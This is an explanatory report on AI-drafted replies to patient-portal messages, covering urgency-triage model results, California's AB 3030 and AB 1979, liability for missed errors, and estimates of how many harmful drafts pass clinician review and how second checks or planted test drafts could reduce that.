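Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues tested this at Mass General Brigham in *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*. Five neurologists labeled 503 messages to an epilepsy clinic as urgent or not urgent. Six language models then labeled the same messages from their text alone. A majority of the neurologists considered 60 of the messages urgent. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

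| Model | Urgent messages found, out of 60 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59 | 95 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 59 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49 | 53 | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 | 50 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 82 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34 | 23 | 60% |

Moura Junior and colleagues emphasize a more flattering result, that five of the six models missed no urgent messages among those on which all five neurologists agreed. But only 13 urgent messages met that standard, and a perfect score on 13 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 75%. The standard also excluded the harder cases, since the neurologists disagreed on 47 of the 60 messages that most of them considered urgent.

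A larger test at Mass General Brigham supports the result for GPT-5. Bruce (2026), in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*, reports that GPT-5 missed none of 134 urgent messages in a set of 1,303. This is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, far below the rate at which the MedStar physicians missed emergencies in drafts. However, the models only had to label each message, while the physicians had to notice that a fluent reply was wrong. Physicians might also have done much better if asked only whether each message was urgent.

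At the rates in the epilepsy study, GPT-5 would flag about 15 of every 50 messages, 9 of them wrongly. That is a lot of false alarms, but they may matter little if they only move messages up the queue. They would matter more if the clinic telephoned every flagged patient. Models with fewer false alarms missed more emergencies, and GPT-OSS 20B missed 26 of the 60.

Ranking messages by urgency would avoid the need to choose a threshold. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) introduces a test in which models compare two patients' messages and pick the more urgent one. The instructions are to judge the medical content, not the tone, and to consider whether a doctor has recently seen the patient about the same problem. Small models with special training scored 15 to 16 points higher than comparable models without it. But a ranking helps only if somebody reads the top messages promptly, and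 clinicians can't tell from it whether a message is dangerous.

A tool in live use at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group identifies high-priority messages with 81% accuracy, and replies went out nearly 17 hours faster, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. The medical group also set up a central hub where clinicians handle many kinds of messages, so the software may not be the only reason replies were faster. Yesil (2026), in *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance*, cautions that accurate classification doesn't by itself improve patients' outcomes.

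The benefit to reviewers of AI drafts would depend on when the flag appears. A clinician who sees "possible emergency" before opening the draft has a reason to doubt a friendly reply about ankle swelling, but may already have accepted the harmless explanation if the flag appears only after they read it. Clinicians might also mistake the absence of a flag for confirmation that the message is routine. An experiment like MedStar's, with flags on only some of the faulty drafts, could measure both effects.

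## Human sign-off as a legal and safety control

In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to a patient about their health must normally tell the patient so, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The state legislature made this rule in *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), and it has applied since January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025).

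### California's disclosure rule and its exemption

AB 3030 applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI for written or spoken messages containing "patient clinical information," meaning information about a patient's health status. This excludes scheduling, billing and other clerical matters. These clinical messages must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced them and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. In an audio message, it must play at the start and the end.

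None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists this exemption among the changes legislators made while the bill was pending. The exemption covers a portal reply that a physician or nurse signs off on. Approval by a scheduler or an unlicensed medical assistant would not be enough, though some hospitals have given drafts to support staff.

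The statute doesn't define "reviewed." It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the clinician to open the chart or record what they checked. The Indian eye surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, and a California doctor who did the same could plausibly claim the exemption.

The exemption therefore assumes that a draft a clinician has read is about as trustworthy as a message the clinician wrote. But the MedStar physicians also read their drafts, and on average they sent two-thirds of the faulty ones without fixing the error. A California clinic could have sent those replies without a disclaimer.

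Patients are unlikely to realise that AI was involved. In one primary care study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, patient advisers could not tell AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages. It is unclear whether a disclaimer would protect patients. They might phone the clinic if they knew that software had written a reassuring reply, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do. In another study in the review, 1,455 people were slightly less satisfied with replies when told that AI had helped write them, which gives hospitals a reason to prefer the exemption to a disclaimer. A legal commentary on LexBlog warns that review could become a rubber stamp and give patients a false sense of security.

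The legislature does not appear to have amended the rule since. In May 2026, Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* listed only the original 2024 act as the section's source. The main new state law on AI in clinical care, California Legislature's *AB 1979*, adds a chapter to a different code.

California's AB 1979, signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Clinics will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgment when a clinical decision support system informs care. They also may not let AI independently perform functions that require a license. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that the law covers AI systems whose recommendations aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A draft telling a breathless patient to wait until his scheduled visit seems to fit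 that description. If it does, a clinic probably couldn't send the draft unreviewed, even with a disclaimer.

AB 1979 makes sign-off more important legally but not more reliable. The law protects the freedom to change any word of a draft, which the MedStar physicians already had when they reviewed the four faulty drafts.

### Who is liable for a missed error

AB 3030 lifts the duty to disclose, but it does not protect against malpractice claims. A physician who sends the amlodipine reply is still responsible for it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of another bill, AB 2575, describes the standard as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful and prudent physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. That standard applies whether or not the physician started from an AI draft.

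The hospital and the software developer may also face claims. According to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), defendants in California cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake. In some cases they might call the clinician's failure a "superseding cause," a later event that breaks the causal link between an earlier fault and the injury and ends liability for that fault.

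AB 2575 would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system. Defendants could still have presented evidence about the clinician's share of the fault. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979, and his veto message did not discuss liability. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that Newsom objected in the message to a different provision, on retaliation against workers, which would have left the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards.

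The superseding-cause argument may be weak for portal drafts even without AB 2575. A foreseeable later mistake generally doesn't release the earlier party from liability, and a vendor or hospital that knew of the MedStar result would have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee a reviewer missing an error.

The same result could help the clinician. If 13 of 20 practicing physicians miss an error, a physician sued over it can argue that a reasonably careful colleague might have missed it too. That argument might work for a misspelled drug name, but it is less likely to work for a child with textbook signs of ketoacidosis, because common practice doesn't always amount to reasonable care. How a court would divide responsibility among the clinician, the hospital and the developer is uncertain.

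The California Nurses Association cosponsored AB 2575, while the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, was among its opponents in the spring of 2026. The bill's author argued that health workers risk blame when they follow AI recommendations that fail. A coalition of health care and business groups warned of "perverse liability incentives." In a later letter, published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition that included physicians and hospitals opposed the bill partly on the grounds that health care professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility." That fairly describes what the law expects of clinicians, but the MedStar experiment gives reason to doubt that they can meet that expectation.

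### How far to rely on vigilance

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a 2024 *JAMA* commentary by Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, cautions against relying too heavily on human oversight to keep AI safe, because people make mistakes and are not reliably vigilant. It suggests designing systems to make vigilance more effective. Regulators in the United States and Europe recommend clinician review, as does the World Health Organization, but *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The article also argues that review depends on the fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

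Some people who favor keeping clinicians in charge have similar doubts. The legislator who wrote AB 1979 argued that a human in the loop is "not a panacea," according to the Medical Board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the bill. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two coauthors warn that AI assistance could place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

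Fear of contradicting the software is probably a minor cause of missed errors in portal replies. Inattention and honest agreement with the draft seem more likely causes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues begin with a thyroid nodule that looks like a harmless cyst to the doctor but that an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. A doctor who overrules the tool must document why, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Overruling a portal draft is much easier, since the clinician can click "start blank reply" without giving a reason.

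Tim Burdick, the family physician who coauthored the Dartmouth study, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that he doesn't "foresee a time" when a portal can reply to a patient without a clinician editing the message first. He expects better models to make that editing quicker and less tiring. His team's example of the woman with nausea shows that clinicians know things worth adding to a draft. But her physician wrote the reply independently, so the example doesn't show whether clinicians would think to add them when editing a draft.

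Burdick and the critics are partly answering different questions. Burdick compares reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, and a review that catches one dangerous error in three is better than none. The critics ask how much else should depend on that review. A hospital might accept a less accurate drafting model because clinicians will check its output, and a legislature might drop the warning to patients for the same reason. Catching a third of the dangerous errors may not make up for either decision.

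The longer-term disagreement is harder to reconcile. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. For now, he wants hospitals and regulators to give reviewing clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. Eventually, he wants hospitals and regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work without constant oversight, including where medical resources are scarce. For portal replies, the choice between his view and Burdick's depends largely on whether clinicians' edits still make drafts safer as models improve. There was no sign that the retina specialists' edits did, but that experiment was small and used GPT-4.

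### How many harmful messages get through

The main studies each measured a different step between a faulty draft and the patient. Multiplying their results gives a rough idea of how many harmful errors review lets through:

harmful messages sent = replies × share started from a draft × share of those drafts with a harmful error × miss rate

If clinicians use AI drafts for 20% of 1,000 replies (Stanford's utilization rate), 7% of those drafts have the potential for severe harm (Boston's rate), and reviewers miss two-thirds of those (MedStar's miss rate), then about 9 potentially severely harmful drafts would get past review (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.07 × 2/3).

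| Assumptions, per 1,000 replies | Drafts used | Used drafts with a harmful error | Sent with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% use | 200 | 14 | 9 |
| 60% use | 600 | 42 | 28 |
| 20% use, with used drafts 60% cleaner | 200 | 5.6 | 4 |

The third row is based on Stanford's audit, in which used drafts had about 60% fewer flagged errors than discarded ones. It may be too optimistic, because clinicians seem to screen out obvious faults better than dangerous ones. The benefit might also shrink as use rises, because clinicians who accept most drafts are doing less screening. If used drafts still had 60% fewer flagged errors at 60% use, about 11 harmful messages would go out instead of 28.

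These figures are illustrative, since no hospital has measured all the inputs together. The 7% is for GPT-4's drafts, and the best current models probably do better. Replacing MedStar's two-thirds with 43% or 89%, the outer limits of the confidence intervals for its errors, would change the first result from 9 harmful messages to 6 or 12. The formula also leaves out mistakes that clinicians introduce while editing, and it doesn't estimate how many patients the harmful messages would injure.

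The drafts increase the number of harmful messages sent if the same clinicians, writing the 200 replies themselves, would have made a harmful error in fewer than about 4.7% of them, and reduce it if they would have made one in more. This break-even point is the share of faulty drafts multiplied by the miss rate (7% × 2/3). The utilization rate changes the size of the effect but not the break-even point. If 60% fewer drafts were faulty, the break-even point would fall to about 1.9%.

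In one earlier experiment, raters judged about 10% of the Indian surgeons' handwritten answers harmful, which is above 4.7%. In another, only about 2% of the grades for the American retina specialists' answers indicated possible harm, which is below it. The comparison is rough because neither study used Boston's measure of severe harm. Still, the same drafting tool could plausibly help patients at one hospital and hurt them at another.

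The comparison also has to involve the same kinds of messages, since clinicians may use drafts mainly for easy ones. If they do, a hospital that compared replies based on drafts with its average reply written without one, which would include the hard cases, would make the drafts look safer than they are.

### What a second check adds

In the first row of the table, clinicians use 14 drafts with a harmful error and miss about 9. A second check, by software or another person, could catch some of those 9. The number it catches depends on whether it tends to miss the same errors as the clinician.

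A checker that finds half of all harmful errors also finds half of the errors the clinician missed, if its misses are independent of the clinician's. The chance that both miss an error is then 2/3 × 1/2, or one in three. If someone acts on every correct alarm, about 5 of the 14 errors get through.

A checker with the same overall performance could do much better or worse:

| Which 7 of the 14 errors the checker finds | Harmful messages sent |
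|---|---|
| All from among those the clinician missed | 2 |
| Half of those the clinician missed and half of the rest | 5 |
| As many as possible from those the clinician caught anyway | 7 |

A hospital that tested the checker only on its own would measure 50% sensitivity in all three cases. The more useful figure is the share of errors missed by clinicians that the checker catches.

The clinician and the checker will probably miss many of the same errors. An omission leaves no false sentence for either to notice. If a specialist's letter never reached the record, neither can use it. They may also share outdated medical knowledge.

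One check can also weaken the other. A nurse who knows that a physician has already approved a reply may read it less carefully, and so may a clinician who knows that software will scan every message. If this raised the clinician's miss rate from two-thirds to five-sixths, harmful messages sent in the independent case would rise from about 5 to about 6. That is still fewer than 9, but it depends on people continuing to take the software's flags seriously, and more than half of the flags from Stanford's checker were wrong by its physician reviewer's standard.

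Giving the second checker different information should make its misses more independent. It could read the patient's message and record without the draft and judge how soon someone needs to see or call the patient, so a fluent reply about ankle swelling couldn't influence it. The clinician could also mark the message urgent or routine before seeing the draft. In the dermatology experiment, physicians deferred less to AI when they had formed their own opinion first, though nobody seems to have tested this with portal messages.

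### Changing the review process

Hospitals could also change which drafts clinicians see and how they review them. There is little evidence for specific changes, and most of it comes from other tasks.

Withholding drafts for messages that report new symptoms would target the most dangerous errors, since most of the harmful drafts in the Boston study misjudged or failed to convey urgency. This is technically feasible because Stanford's system already withheld drafts for some messages, such as those with attachments. But the software would have to look for symptoms anywhere in the message, because sorting messages by topic wouldn't be enough. The man on amlodipine asks when to take his pill, so Stanford's classifier might well have labeled his message as one about medications.

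As a rough calculation, suppose that 50 of the 200 used drafts answer messages about new symptoms, that these 50 contain two-thirds of the harmful errors, and that the software withholds 90% of these 50 drafts. The number of harmful messages sent from drafts would fall from about 9 to about 4, but clinicians would have to write the 45 replies themselves. If 5% of those replies contained a harmful error, the total would be about 6. Withholding the drafts would increase the total number of harmful messages only if clinicians made harmful errors in more than about 12% of the replies they wrote themselves.

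Clinicians who knew about the policy might take the presence of a draft as a sign that the message was routine, which would be a problem for messages the software failed to recognize.

A panel beside the message could list the medications, test results and appointments the draft relies on, with dates. A clinician could then spot a drug the patient stopped in March without searching the chart. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a Johns Hopkins team showed clinicians and others an experimental interface for portal AI, some of the feedback was that users needed more information about the patient to assess the output.

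This would do little about omissions and could make them harder to notice. For the amlodipine draft, the panel would correctly show that the man started the drug two weeks ago and has a visit on the 14th. Both facts support the draft but have no bearing on his sore calf. Accurate facts could make a bad draft look verified, as with the cited passages in the dermatology question experiment. A panel might be safer if it also listed the symptoms in the patient's message that the draft didn't address, but software would first have to identify them reliably.

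A hospital could cap the number of drafts a clinician reviews in one sitting, or set aside time for the work. For a physician who answers 50 messages a day, spending one more minute on each used draft would add 10 minutes a day if 20% of the drafts are used, and 30 minutes if 60% are. A hospital that bought the tool to save time might be reluctant to set aside this time, and a strict cap could delay replies to urgent messages.

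The benefit of a cap is also uncertain. The MedStar physicians reviewed only 18 drafts each and still missed most of the errors. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second limit didn't make experts abandon correct estimates more often after wrong advice. More time would probably help most when clinicians use it to look something up, as the experiment with the literature search system suggests. A hospital might therefore benefit more from requiring clinicians to check the chart for certain messages than from a general cap.

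A hospital could measure how often its clinicians miss errors by occasionally replacing a real draft in their inboxes with a faulty one. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors might also help clinicians stay alert, because they would encounter mistakes more often. No published study appears to have tried this with portal messages.

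The main danger is that a planted error could reach a patient, so the software would have to hold the reply when the clinician clicked "send," reveal the error and restore the original draft. Clinicians would also need to know that the program exists, and they might resent spending time on deliberately bad drafts.

Hospitals could start with a test system outside the live record. Johns Hopkins has one that has run on 6,941 real messages from 497 patients. Its designers say most AI tools for portal messages reach clinicians long before anyone has studied them with realistic data. They have not yet measured how accurate the system's drafts are or whether reviewers catch errors in them. The software that hides patients' identities also removes some medication names, which would have to change before anyone could use the system to test whether reviewers notice a wrong drug.

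In a live inbox, clinicians would ignore many of the planted drafts. If they used 20% of them, a hospital would need to plant about 500 to see 100 used, and more if clinicians screened out the faulty ones. If clinicians missed the errors in 67 of those 100 drafts, the 95% interval for the hospital's miss rate would run from 57% to 75%. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement after a change in the review process. Judging individuals would be much harder. If a clinician used 12 planted drafts in a year and missed the errors in 8, the interval would run from 39% to 86%.
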